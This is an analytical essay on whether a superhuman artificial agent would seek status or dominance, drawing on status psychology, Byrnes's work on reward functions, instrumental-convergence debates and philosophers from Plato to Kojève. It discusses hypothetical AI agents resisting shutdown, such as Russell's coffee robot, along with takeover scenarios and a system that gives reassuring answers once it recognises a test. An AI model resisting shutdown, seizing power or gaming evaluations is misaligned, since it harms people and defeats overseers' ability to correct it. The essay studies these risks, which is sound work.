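# Status-seeking and dominance drives in a superhuman artificial agent

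## What status, prestige and dominance are, and why an artificial agent might want them

Status is a person's standing in a group, shown by how far others defer to them. Most people want to be admired, a few also want to be feared, and much of what happens in offices and playgrounds is about who gives way to whom. The motive does harm, but the harm is usually limited because rivals push back, fights can hurt whoever starts them, and courts or voters can remove people who overreach. What would the same motive do in an artificial agent that no person or coalition could beat? Would such an agent need it to have pride or shame, or to respect norms? Nobody has observed such an agent, so the evidence has to come from people, other animals and much weaker machines.

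### Three terms

If one friend's suggestion usually settles where a group of friends will eat, that friend has status in the group. Steven Byrnes's *Social status part 2/2* follows an earlier blog post and defines status as a tacit shared understanding of how much someone can lead before the others push back. Much of the argument about status drives in AI comes from Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher.

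Dominance is status that others yield because they fear what someone can do to them. An employee who detests her boss does what he says because he can fire her. Prestige is status that others give freely because they admire someone or want to learn from them. A rock star can't hurt his fans, and they still want his autograph. (Byrnes borrows both examples from the blogger Scott Alexander.)

Status, prestige and dominance describe relationships more than kinds of people. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) describes a schoolteacher whom some students obey to avoid punishment and others obey because they respect the teacher's competence. Social psychologists mostly use "status" to mean respect alone, while biologists often use it to mean fighting rank. Evolutionary psychologists count prestige and dominance as two types of status, which is the most convenient usage here.

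### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers had long disagreed about whether people gain status by being useful or by being frightening. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, proposed that both happen, for different evolutionary reasons. Dominance, which is status gained through fear, is the older of the two. Many animals settle who yields to whom by fights or threats, which saves them from fighting again over every piece of food. Prestige, which is status gained by being useful to others, came with culture. Once humans lived by skills they had to learn from one another, they benefited from identifying the most successful people and copying them. Copying well takes a lot of time near the person being copied, so learners evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves with the people they wanted to copy, offering deference in exchange for access.

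If that is right, an AI system that knew more than anybody would attract prestige whether or not it wanted any. But deference may not track knowledge very closely. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (2019) reports both prestige and dominance hierarchies in real groups, but no relation between either kind and knowledge of the task.

In the main experiment on the distinction, Cheng and colleagues put 191 students into 36 single-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student first privately ranked fifteen items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had twenty minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a $5 bonus for every member if it scored well. Members then rated each other on dominance ("I'm afraid of him/her"), prestige ("I respect and admire him/her"), influence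 and likability. Two research assistants who did not know the hypotheses watched videos of the discussions and gave their own ratings. The researchers also measured influence without relying on anyone's opinion, by calculating how close the group's final ranking came to each member's private one.

The table gives the correlations with dominance and prestige as group members rated them. Zero means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

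| Measure | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, according to group members | .68 | .57 |
| Influence, according to outside observers | .57 | .38 |
| Influence on the group's actual ranking | .17 | .17 |
| Likability, according to group members | −.06 | .73 |
| Likability, according to outside observers | −.18 | .38 |

Dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated (.01), so the two measures were not just picking out the same confident students. Both correlated with influence, even when the researchers held liking constant, but only prestige correlated with being liked. In a second study, 59 other students watched two minutes of clips from the groups while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They looked at a person for about two seconds longer for each extra point of dominance or prestige they gave that person, after controlling for how much the person talked and where he or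 she sat.

The large numbers in the first row deserve less weight because the same people rated the fear, the respect and the influence. Dominance and prestige together explain 84 per cent of the variation in perceived influence, but only about 12 per cent of the variation in the actual ranking. The fear was also mild, with an average dominance score of 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. The experiment supports the idea that a little intimidation can work alongside respect in a group of rough equals. It provides almost no evidence about a group with one member whom the others cannot resist.

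### Whether dominance is really a separate route

In *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) doubt that fear alone raises a person's status. They used 240 traits, acts and events, such as being physically strong or doing charity work, which 2,751 people in 14 countries had rated for their effect on a person's status. Another 515 people, all Americans, judged what each item showed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit others and to harm them. Each of these four measures was associated with higher status when considered alone. But they overlap, because a strong man can protect people as well as hurt them. When the researchers put all four in one statistical model, the ability and willingness to benefit others were by far the stronger predictors, with standardised effects between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to do harm had an effect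 of 0.11 for men and no reliable effect for women, and willingness to do harm had no reliable effect for either.

This is strong evidence about what makes people think more highly of someone. It may not apply to the employee and her detested boss, since she can think very little of him and still obey him.

Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in Humans*, argue that dominance is a separate route to status from prestige. They cite evidence that dominance predicts influence and reproductive success independently of prestige, and studies in which infants of six to ten months use size and strength to predict who will get their way. They also explain why the two are hard to separate outside the laboratory. A respected leader attracts a coalition, which gives the leader the means to punish disloyal followers and outsiders, and fame can turn into money and office. Two of the three also worked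 on the moon-landing experiment, and one of them co-wrote the original theory, so an independent test carries extra weight.

Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, studied four rural Colombian communities. They asked 496 people which neighbours they saw as prestigious or dominant. The participants then played three games in which they could anonymously give coins to particular neighbours, take coins from them, or pay to destroy some of their coins. People seen as prestigious received more gifts, friendship and trust. Those seen as dominant also received somewhat more gifts and friendship, but they were more distrusted, and others more often paid to destroy their coins. In three of the four communities, people also took more coins from them. Overall, people with a stronger reputation for dominance earned less from other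 people's choices.

Prestige and dominance seem to be different things, and the dispute is about how much dominance benefits those who use it. In Colombia, it served them badly when their targets could retaliate unseen. An agent beyond anyone's reach would not face the same retaliation.

### Reward functions, innate drives and learned strategies

Whether an artificial agent would care about status, prestige or dominance depends on where its wants come from. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, a reward function scores the results, and the program shifts towards whatever scored well. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a program that plays board games. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training makes the program better and better at winning, but if the signs are swapped, the same program becomes an expert at losing.

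In his other example, programmers penalise lying. But the penalty can only come when something detects the lie, so in practice they are penalising getting caught, and an agent that never expects to get caught may learn the wrong lesson.

Byrnes thinks the human brain also has a reward function, made up of innate drives that treat pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, for example. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his picture as a learning subsystem that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets the goals and rewards. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to those drives. Byrnes grants that this is controversial among neuroscientists, though he attributes much of the controversy to how broadly people define reinforcement learning.

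An innate drive, then, is a want that comes from the genome, whereas a learned strategy is something a person picks up because it gets them something else. People keep back from cliff edges both because they know what a fall would do and because looking straight down makes them anxious anyway. In other cases, only one of the two is present. Wariness of loaded guns is learned, since nobody is born with it. Reluctance to play with a large spider can be innate, since many people feel it even when they know the spider is harmless.

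People could learn to want admiration, since everybody finds out that good things happen to people whom others like. Byrnes argues in *Valence & Liking / Admiring* that the desire is instead an innate drive. He has since largely disowned the post, and a June 2026 note at the top advises readers not to bother with it, but he now holds this claim with more confidence. His reasons are that the desire appears early in life, that its strength varies a lot between people, and that people mostly can't stop caring about admiration even when it makes no practical difference. He adds, more tentatively, that high-functioning sociopaths seem to rely on learned strategies in their social lives and are unusually willing to play for pity, which gets favours but not admiration.

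Brain imaging can't yet do much to check these observations and impressions. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), almost no imaging study isolates freely given deference from rank in general. Whether the desire for deference is innate or learned matters for machines because a programmer can leave out an innate drive, but a learned strategy could appear in any capable agent that found deference useful for some other goal.

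### Why anyone would give an AI human-like drives

Byrnes thinks that leaving social drives out of an AI altogether, as a precaution, would go very badly. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) deals with brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns and plans as the human brain does, with a reward function its programmers choose. (Today's language models are not brain-like in this sense.) He expects that such a system would by default pursue its reward with callous indifference to people, and would lie and hide what it had done whenever that helped. The human reward function sometimes leads to compassion and respect for norms, so a designer with no better idea of how to produce those traits might as well start with the one mechanism known to produce them.

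Byrnes lists four social drives that matter most. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is feeling good. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to believe that people who matter to you feel good about you. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes a person want to pick fights with enemies. Byrnes would leave the last two out of an artificial agent. Sympathy Reward alone isn't enough, because an agent that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and drug them. He relies on Approval Reward to provide honesty, pride in behaving well and respect for what other people want.

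By Byrnes's own account, Approval Reward is also a source of status-seeking. He says designers should not slavishly copy human instincts, and he lists status-seeking, along with bloodlust and teenage angst, among the things an AGI should not have. It is less clear whether a designer can remove status-seeking and keep the respect for norms. In his valence post, Byrnes called the prospect of an AGI with the full suite of human status-seeking behaviours "terrifying", but he also wondered whether one part of it, the drive to feel liked or admired, might help make an AGI safe, because he thinks it is a major part of why people follow norms. He had no strong opinion then. In more recent notes, he favours using something like Approval Reward, with many reservations.

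*Social status part 2/2* proposes that people have two drives, one to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, each much stronger in some people than in others. It rejects the idea of a single innate drive to be in charge. If the paper is correct, a programmer could give an artificial agent the first drive without the second.

The evidence for two drives is weaker than the evidence for two kinds of status. Cheng and colleagues found two strategies for gaining influence, but a single desire for rank, pursued in two ways, would produce the same data. *Dominance and Prestige*, a review, cites work in which people who use one strategy more also tend to use the other more, and attributes this to a shared motivation for high rank. Leaving out the drive to feel feared would not guarantee a harmless agent either, because the admired leader whom Zeng and colleagues describe gains the power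 to coerce people without needing to want it.

### What "able to win every contest" means

Here, a superhuman agent is an artificial agent that can win any contest with any person or coalition of people, including a fight, a negotiation, a race for money or votes, and an argument in front of an audience. We stipulate this ability, whether or not it is likely, to remove the human opposition that normally limits status-seeking and ask what the motive does without it. Byrnes assumes something similar in his notes, a superintelligence that could disempower humanity if it wanted to.

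The stipulation covers only people, so the agent might still have other AIs as rivals, unless it acted first to prevent them. Byrnes supposes that if one group can build brain-like AGI, many others will manage it within a year or two, and quite possibly within months. The agent's own copies could also be rivals. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes the commercial dream as unlimited copies of Jeff Bezos for a dollar an hour. If the original wants to outrank everybody, each copy presumably does too, and they can't all succeed.

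An agent that wins every contest may still not know everything. It could misjudge whether someone's admiration was sincere, or what its rule would lead to in fifty years. It might not even know that it was unbeatable, and until it did, it would have some of the same reasons for caution as an agent that can lose.

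## Wanting status for its own sake and seeking power as a means

Some prominent scientists think that people who fear an AI takeover have mistaken a primate habit for a property of intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that stories about machines deposing their masters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, it came from natural selection, which is a competition. Pinker later wrote in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but that intelligent systems in general need not have those goals.

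Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the same case in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans are also clever but don't seek dominance. AI systems didn't evolve by natural selection, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct, let alone a wish to rule.

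Pinker's opponents accept much of this. Bostrom (2012) used the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is close to Pinker's point. For example, a brilliant AI could want nothing but paperclips. The two sides disagree about what such an AI would do to get them.

### Power as a means to something else

People want some things for their own sake, which are terminal motives, and other things as a means, which are instrumental motives. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different terminal motives would come to share many instrumental ones. This argument, which Bostrom developed in 2012, is usually called instrumental convergence. An agent can't finish its work if somebody switches it off, and it won't finish if somebody changes its goal. More money, energy and computing power help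 with almost any goal.

In a public exchange with LeCun, Zador and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan, given that reward, is to press the button, even if the robot has no hatred, testosterone or survival instinct.

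LeCun replied that the coffee-fetching robot has no more use for self-preservation once the coffee has arrived. He said nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, any more than they would build a car without brakes. If the safeguards failed, he argued, engineers could change the objective or send a specialised machine to neutralise the first one. He also thought that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than hardwired objectives do. Russell answered that companies install the wrong objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook no longer maximised clicks, and Russell asked why it would have stopped if clicks were the right thing to maximise.

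Most of LeCun's remedies depend on people being able to overrule the machine. They can't overrule a superhuman agent, so its safeguards would have to work the first time. His specialised machine might still help, since it wouldn't rely on people to overrule the agent. Zador made a better point for this case, which is that an omnipotent robot would have endless ways to protect itself without hurting anybody, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a machine nobody can ever switch off. That's fair, but people would much prefer a robot that shields its off switch to one that kills them.

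People still make this argument. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), a sceptical reporter asks the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct. Hinton answers that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complained that everyone in the exchange had failed to ask the real question, which was how likely it is, given what we believe about an agent's objective, that seeking power is the agent's best course or that the agent will learn to seek it.

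### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to answer the first half of that question with a proof. They model the world as a finite set of states. The agent moves from state to state, collects the reward in each, and always follows the best possible plan. Its power in a state is how much reward it could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

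Suppose an agent can either let itself be shut down or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the largest reward in only 6 of them, so in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on.

The theorem generalises this by considering every way of shuffling which states get which rewards in a given reward function. If the long-run options down one path include a copy of the options down another, the path with more options will be best in at least as many of the shuffled versions. Shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so an agent that cares about its long-run average reward will usually do better by avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best not to die straight away, although most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.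 *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the bound from "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" for a toy environment, and suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make immediate death Pac-Man's best move.

The proof assumes perfect planning in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. It also counts reward functions regardless of how likely anyone is to build them, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones. They conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not yet understand formally when seeking power, in their sense, means taking it from others.

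### Whether a useful thing is worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks that people arguing for instrumental convergence often confuse what would be useful to have with what it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail.

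Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires come from a random draw. In any one-off choice between two options, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The result looks so different from Turner's partly because Sia can care about what she does as well as where she ends up. If she loves calculating the digits of pi, she may not want to stop to disempower humanity. When she has more options, or a series of choices to make, Gallow finds that she leans towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires and having more choices later on. He finds no such bias towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement.

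Even the tendency of agents to keep their goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that an agent isn't irrational if it drops a goal, because it then no longer has the goal it would be failing to serve.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help with many goals. But he doubts that many agents would pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity, as the argument for catastrophe requires. Money is useful to him, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

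Thorstad has two good objections to using the theorem as a forecast. The first replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. Dreamland now has the most options, so the theorem's way of counting implies that most agents would want to go there. If that seems silly, we should also hesitate to draw conclusions from shutdown being a single state. The second objection is that Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he assigns to these four options would rank a crime first, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became a criminal.

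These objections work well for agents whose training went roughly as planned. Thorstad's evidence that training will go as planned is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused for sensible reasons, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what an agent would do.

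*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Christian Tarsney, 2025) gives an intermediate answer. Tarsney also draws an agent's goals at random, and he measures its power by the range of outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, that it could bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. An agent satisfied by nearly any outcome wants the power to prevent the few it would consider disasters, while an agent satisfied by very few outcomes wants the power to bring those about. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

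The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney thinks most agents would find that tempting unless they already had very good prospects or the costs were very high. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most about a superhuman agent. Unlike Gallow pursuing his billion, such an agent needn't worry about losing to anyone. It might still find taking over costly, as Gallow would point out, because a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, and an agent could dislike ruling people. None of this shows that real training produces anything like random goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim that it does.

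### Two agents in full control

Suppose two superhuman agents have each taken full control of a separate world. One wants to make as many chairs as possible, and the other wants to rank first.

An agent whose sole goal is to make chairs cares about people only as far as they affect that goal. While people can still interfere, it has a reason to disarm them. Once they can't, that reason is gone, but they still use land and fuel. An agent that wants as many chairs as possible may kill everyone to get those resources, without malice. It might ignore people if a few million chairs were enough.

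The agent that wants to rank first has a reason to keep people alive, at least if it wants status, because status consists in other people's deference. That doesn't mean it would treat them well. It needs living people to admire or fear it, and if it wants to be feared, it might go on hurting them long after they had given up. The chair-maker, which seeks power only as a means, would have no reason to spend effort on that.

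Whether an agent that seeks power as a means ever has enough depends on its goal. LeCun's coffee robot is finished when the coffee arrives, but the chair-maker can always make another chair. An agent that wants status for its own sake can't rise above first place, but it has to stay there, and every new AI, including its own copies, is a possible challenger. If it isn't sure that it's unbeatable, it may see newborn children as challengers too. Its desire for status has no limit if it wants the widest possible lead, or if it finds each act of deference rewarding, as a hungry person does each meal.

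The chair-maker doesn't need anyone to look at its chairs. An agent that only wanted the top score on some list could do without an audience too. A human-like status drive is different because it depends on other minds, or at least on beliefs about them, as Byrnes's Approval Reward does. Zador's force field would keep such an agent safe without getting it any of the admiration it wanted. (Whether deference from people who have no choice would satisfy it is an old question in philosophy.)

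People could have tried to bargain with the chair-maker before it took over. They might have offered it factories, forests and most of the asteroid belt in return for leaving the Earth alone, and both sides could have done better than in a war. Once it has taken over, they have little to offer that it can't take, and no way to hold it to an agreement. The agent that wants to rank first has less use for such an offer even before a takeover, because half the asteroid belt doesn't help it if somebody else gets the other half and the two are equals.

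### Why nobody can share first place

Rank is a positional good, which means its value depends on where someone stands relative to others. One party's gain is therefore another's loss, since anyone who climbs from fifth to fourth pushes somebody else down. By contrast, doubling everyone's income would make them all richer without changing their income ranking.

Several people can have absolute power over the same thing at once, though they can't all hold the highest rank. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that if any of them suggested a topping, the rest would go along with it. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. Power does become at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way, but even then they can sometimes divide what they're fighting over or produce more of it, which isn't possible when two agents both insist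 on being first.

Rivals could still take turns or toss a coin to avoid a damaging fight. This benefits rivals who might lose, but an agent that always wins gains little from it unless winning would harm the agent or use up a lot of its resources.

Some other bargains could still work. People who don't care about rank might willingly bow to the agent every morning in return for medicine and a quiet life, since the agent would gain status it values without taking anything they care about. The deal fails if the people can't stand being subordinates or if the agent enjoys its subordinates' resentment.

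Being liked isn't positional in the same way, because people can make a new friend without liking their old ones any less. A drive to feel liked would therefore avoid much of the problem, unless the agent wanted to be liked more than anyone else.

### Telling the motives apart

Before they took control, the two agents could have behaved in much the same way. The chair-maker might seek admiration because people help those they admire, and the other agent might buy factories because wealth impresses people. If a real system boasts or tries to gain authority, we can't tell why from that behavior alone.

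To tell whether a system wants status for its own sake, researchers would need to test it where status has no other use. They could let it finish its task and then see whether it will give up something it values to get credit from people who can never help or harm it again. An agent that wants status only as a means shouldn't make that trade. Byrnes uses the same kind of evidence to argue that the human desire for admiration is innate.

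One test would have the system choose between getting ten units of a resource while a rival gets twenty, and getting eight while the rival gets five. Taking the eight suggests that the system cares about rank, provided that the rival could never use the extra resources against it. Researchers could also guarantee that somebody else will finish the system's project. If the system then loses interest in being in charge, it probably wanted control as a means of finishing the project.

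One trial wouldn't show much about whether a system wants status for its own sake. A system that had learned to seek credit because credit once brought rewards might keep seeking it for a while out of habit, so researchers should check whether the behaviour fades with experience. Reading the reward function would help if programmers had written a status drive into it, but an agent can learn to want something other than what they meant to reward. A capable system might also recognise the tests and give reassuring answers. Researchers would have to run the tests early, because nobody could act on the results once the system could win every contest.

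### When programmers supply the drive

The objection that AI has no urge to dominate is still popular, and Boudry (2026) recently restated it in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*. He explains the distinction behind it in *What Does AI Want?*. He argues that evolved creatures have a sense of self, a deep impulse to preserve it, and non-negotiable drives that persist across contexts, whereas digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. He may be right about language models. But programmers who copied human social drives into a brain-like AGI would be deliberately giving it drives much closer to those of evolved creatures.

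Pinker and LeCun's argument that AI won't have an urge to dominate has the same gap. They say the urge comes from particular evolved circuits and not from intelligence, which may well be true, but their conclusion also requires that engineers not build anything like those circuits. When LeCun told the BBC that robots would not have human drives such as hunger, power and self-preservation, he was predicting what engineers will choose to do. Byrnes is already arguing for building in at least one human social drive, the drive for approval. If hardwired objectives influence behaviour more than subgoals, as LeCun says, he should worry more about a built-in status drive than about Russell's coffee robot.

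Even if programmers gave the agent a desire for approval but not for dominance, it would still have a reason to seek power, because controlling the world would help it win approval, just as it would help a chair-making agent make chairs.

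## Philosophers on the desire for recognition

An agent that wanted people's admiration could force everyone to bow and still not be admired. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about the desire for recognition, which is the desire to have others acknowledge one's worth, and about whether force can satisfy it. They wrote about princes, slaves and citizens, and because they offered arguments rather than measurements, their work can help show what follows from wanting recognition, but not how many people want it or how badly.

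### Anger, glory and comparison

Plato's *Republic* divides the soul into reason, appetite and *thymos*, usually translated as "spirit", the part with which people feel anger. Socrates tells the story of Leontius, who notices corpses at a place of execution and is both repelled and eager to look. He resists for a while, then runs up to the bodies and curses his own eyes for enjoying the sight. Socrates concludes that anger is distinct from appetite, since the two can conflict. It is also distinct from reason, because small children are full of rage long before they can reason.

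Plato thinks that the spirited part of the soul naturally supports reason. The nobler a man is, the less he resents a punishment he believes he deserves, and the harder he fights when he thinks someone has wronged him. But a bad upbringing can corrupt this part, and even good people sometimes have to restrain their anger, as a shepherd calls back a dog.

Leontius is disgusted with himself and doesn't ask anybody for recognition. The story would work just as well if nobody else were on the road. Plato describes the spirited part of the soul as loving victory and honour only later in the *Republic*. He puts self-reproach and ambition in the same part, but Leontius's example doesn't show that one requires the other.

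In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes thought that people without a government would fight for gain, for safety and for glory, by which he meant reputation. They would fight for glory over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". In his view, everyone wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself, and almost everyone thinks himself wiser than most other people, so somebody is bound to feel insulted.

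A few people who love glory can make everyone else more aggressive. Hobbes says that some people enjoy conquest so much that they pursue it further than their safety requires. Their neighbours might have been content with what they had, but they can't survive for long by only defending themselves, so they have to expand too.

Hobbes's argument assumes that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others, so everyone has a reason to want a government strong enough to keep the peace. An agent that could defeat any coalition would not have that reason. Once it knew it was unbeatable, it would also have no need to attack people for safety, but it could still attack them over a slight as small as a smile if it cared about glory.

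Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished two kinds of self-love. *Amour de soi*, or love of oneself, concerns only a person's own needs and is content when they are met. *Amour-propre* depends on comparison with others, and Rousseau writes in *Emile* (1762) that it can never be content, because it makes us want other people to prefer us to themselves, which is impossible.

Rousseau argues in *Emile* that *amour-propre* can never be satisfied because it demands that others prefer us to themselves, which he says is impossible. It is certainly impossible for everyone to be preferred in this way at once, but one person can sometimes manage it, as when a cult leader's followers value his life above their own. Rousseau's argument is therefore a good reason to expect frustration among equals who all have *amour-propre*, but a weaker reason to think that a single very powerful agent couldn't get the devotion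 it wanted.

Several scholars think Rousseau also saw a good side to *amour-propre*. *Rousseau and the Minimal Self* cites Cooper, who considers it necessary for compassion and civic virtue, among other things, and Neuhouser, who says that humans couldn't have rationality, morality or freedom without it. If Neuhouser is right about people, Byrnes's hope of keeping respect for norms while removing status-seeking looks harder to fulfil. Rousseau himself thought *amour-propre* rarely does good without also doing harm.

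### The lord and the bondsman

G. W. F. Hegel, in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), went further than Rousseau by making recognition a condition of being fully self-conscious. He thought recognition has to be mutual, so that nobody can get it properly without also giving it. He imagined two individuals who each want to be acknowledged as independent, and who fight to the death over it. Killing the other would defeat the purpose, because the dead can't acknowledge anyone. Eventually one of them submits out of fear and becomes a bondsman, who works for the other as his lord.

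Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught a famous seminar on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, held that human history began with the fight for recognition. His *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (1969) argues that distinctively human desire is the desire to be desired by someone else. I want the things you value, but I also want you to value me.

1. A person wants someone else to recognise his worth.
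2. Two people who both want this, and who won't give it in return, will fight. By risking their lives, they show that they care about recognition more than survival.
3. If one of them dies, the survivor gets no recognition from him.
4. The winner therefore needs the loser to live and submit. The loser, afraid of dying, accepts him as master and becomes his slave.
5. Recognition satisfies a person only if it comes from someone he considers worthy of giving it.
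6. The master uses the slave as a thing and doesn't consider him worthy.
7. The master therefore hasn't got what he risked his life for. Winning again doesn't help, because it only gives him another slave.

Kojève writes that the master "is recognized by someone whom he does not recognize" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève (1902—1968)*). The master has the pleasure of not working, but no satisfaction. Kojève calls mastery "an existential impasse" (quoted in *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève*). His solution is a society in which everybody recognises everybody else.

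It is doubtful how much of this is Hegel's own view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Kojève's lectures more a reinterpretation than an exegesis, and Arthur (1983) describes Kojève's focus on master and servant as part of a quasi-Marxist reading. According to the Cambridge Blog, recent Hegel scholars have denied that the chapter is about social practices or history, and some think it describes how reason relates to the "inferior" faculties within one mind. Kojève's argument therefore cannot rely on Hegel's authority.

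### What a total victory fails to win

The argument depends most on step 5, the claim that recognition satisfies only when it comes from someone worthy. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama supports this claim from everyday experience in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He points out that we value praise more when we respect the person giving it, and most of all when nobody forced them to. A dog wags its tail at its owner, but it would do the same for a burglar. Stalin presumably got less satisfaction from a crowd that had to cheer on pain of death than Lincoln got from the respect of free people.

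That seems right, but step 5 requires more than "less satisfaction". Forced praise might still be worth something to the person who gets it, and a ruler can collect a great deal of it. Hobbes thought that people seek it, and that a man hurts those who despise him in order to "extort a greater value" from them.

Hegel's text suggests a better reason to think forced praise is worthless. He says that what the bondsman does is really the lord's own action. A lord who dictates his bondsman's opinions therefore learns nothing from them about his own worth, just as an author who writes his own reviews learns nothing from them about whether his book is good. This holds even if the lord regards the bondsman very highly, but it will bother only a lord who wants the praise to be sincere.

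A threat can produce sincere fear but not sincere admiration. Hegel's bondsman has trembled in every fibre of his being, so if the lord wanted to be feared, he has succeeded. The lord-and-bondsman argument can therefore show, at most, that total victory defeats the desire for prestige, not the desire for dominance.

Step 6, the master's contempt for the slave, is also doubtful. Chess champions often respect the people they beat. Kojève's master looks down on his slave for choosing life over honour, which is a warrior's standard. An agent to which everyone has to yield need not despise anyone for yielding. It might still think people poor judges of its work and get little satisfaction from their praise, as a physicist would from a toddler's praise of her equations.

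In one respect, the argument applies better to a superhuman agent than to any human tyrant. A human master can get respect from other masters, whom Hegel's story of two individuals leaves out, but an agent that has beaten everybody has no human equals left. An agent that is certain to win also cannot prove itself by risking its life, as Hegel's lord does. An earlier version of Hegel's account, quoted in *Hegel-by-HyperText Resources*, is closer to this agent's situation, because in it one individual becomes lord over another simply by having more "power of life".

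Even if the argument works, it offers people only limited comfort, because a master who isn't satisfied may not stop. Fukuyama describes masters who keep risking their lives against one another for a province or a throne without getting closer to what they want. An agent that understood the problem beforehand might leave people free to withhold their admiration, since it would otherwise be worth little to the agent. One that discovered the problem only after taking over might look for more people to conquer, or try to manufacture admiration that felt sincere.

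### Wanting to be equal and wanting to be superior

Fukuyama invented words for two forms of the desire for recognition. *Isothymia* is the desire to be recognised as the equal of other people, and *megalothymia* is the desire to be recognised as superior to them. A tyrant who enslaves a neighbouring country has megalothymia, but so does a concert pianist who wants to be known as the foremost interpreter of Beethoven.

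Fukuyama's term "megalothymia", the desire to be recognized as superior, is too broad for the present question because it covers both a tyrant who wants dominance and a pianist who wants prestige. Kojève's argument that recognition from people we don't respect can't satisfy us is a serious problem only for the pianist. Fukuyama also reasons that if recognition from one person is satisfying, recognition from everybody must be more satisfying still, which leads to imperialism. This fits badly with his point that we value recognition most from people whose judgement we trust, since the pianist would gain very little from being recognized by a conquered people who had never heard of Beethoven.

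Fukuyama thinks that liberal democracy solves the problem of master and slave by giving all citizens the same rights, so that each recognises the others. That satisfies isothymia, but it leaves the people who want to be superior, and he describes three older ideas about what to do with them:

- Plato wanted to educate them. His city needs spirited guardians, but a guardian without proper training is like a watchdog that bites its master.
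- Machiavelli wanted to set them against each other and against the people, so that the ambitions of princes and nobles would meet a popular desire for independence.
- Hobbes and Locke hoped to persuade them to give up pride for peace and property. Japan's modernising state later did something similar when it set up former samurai in business.

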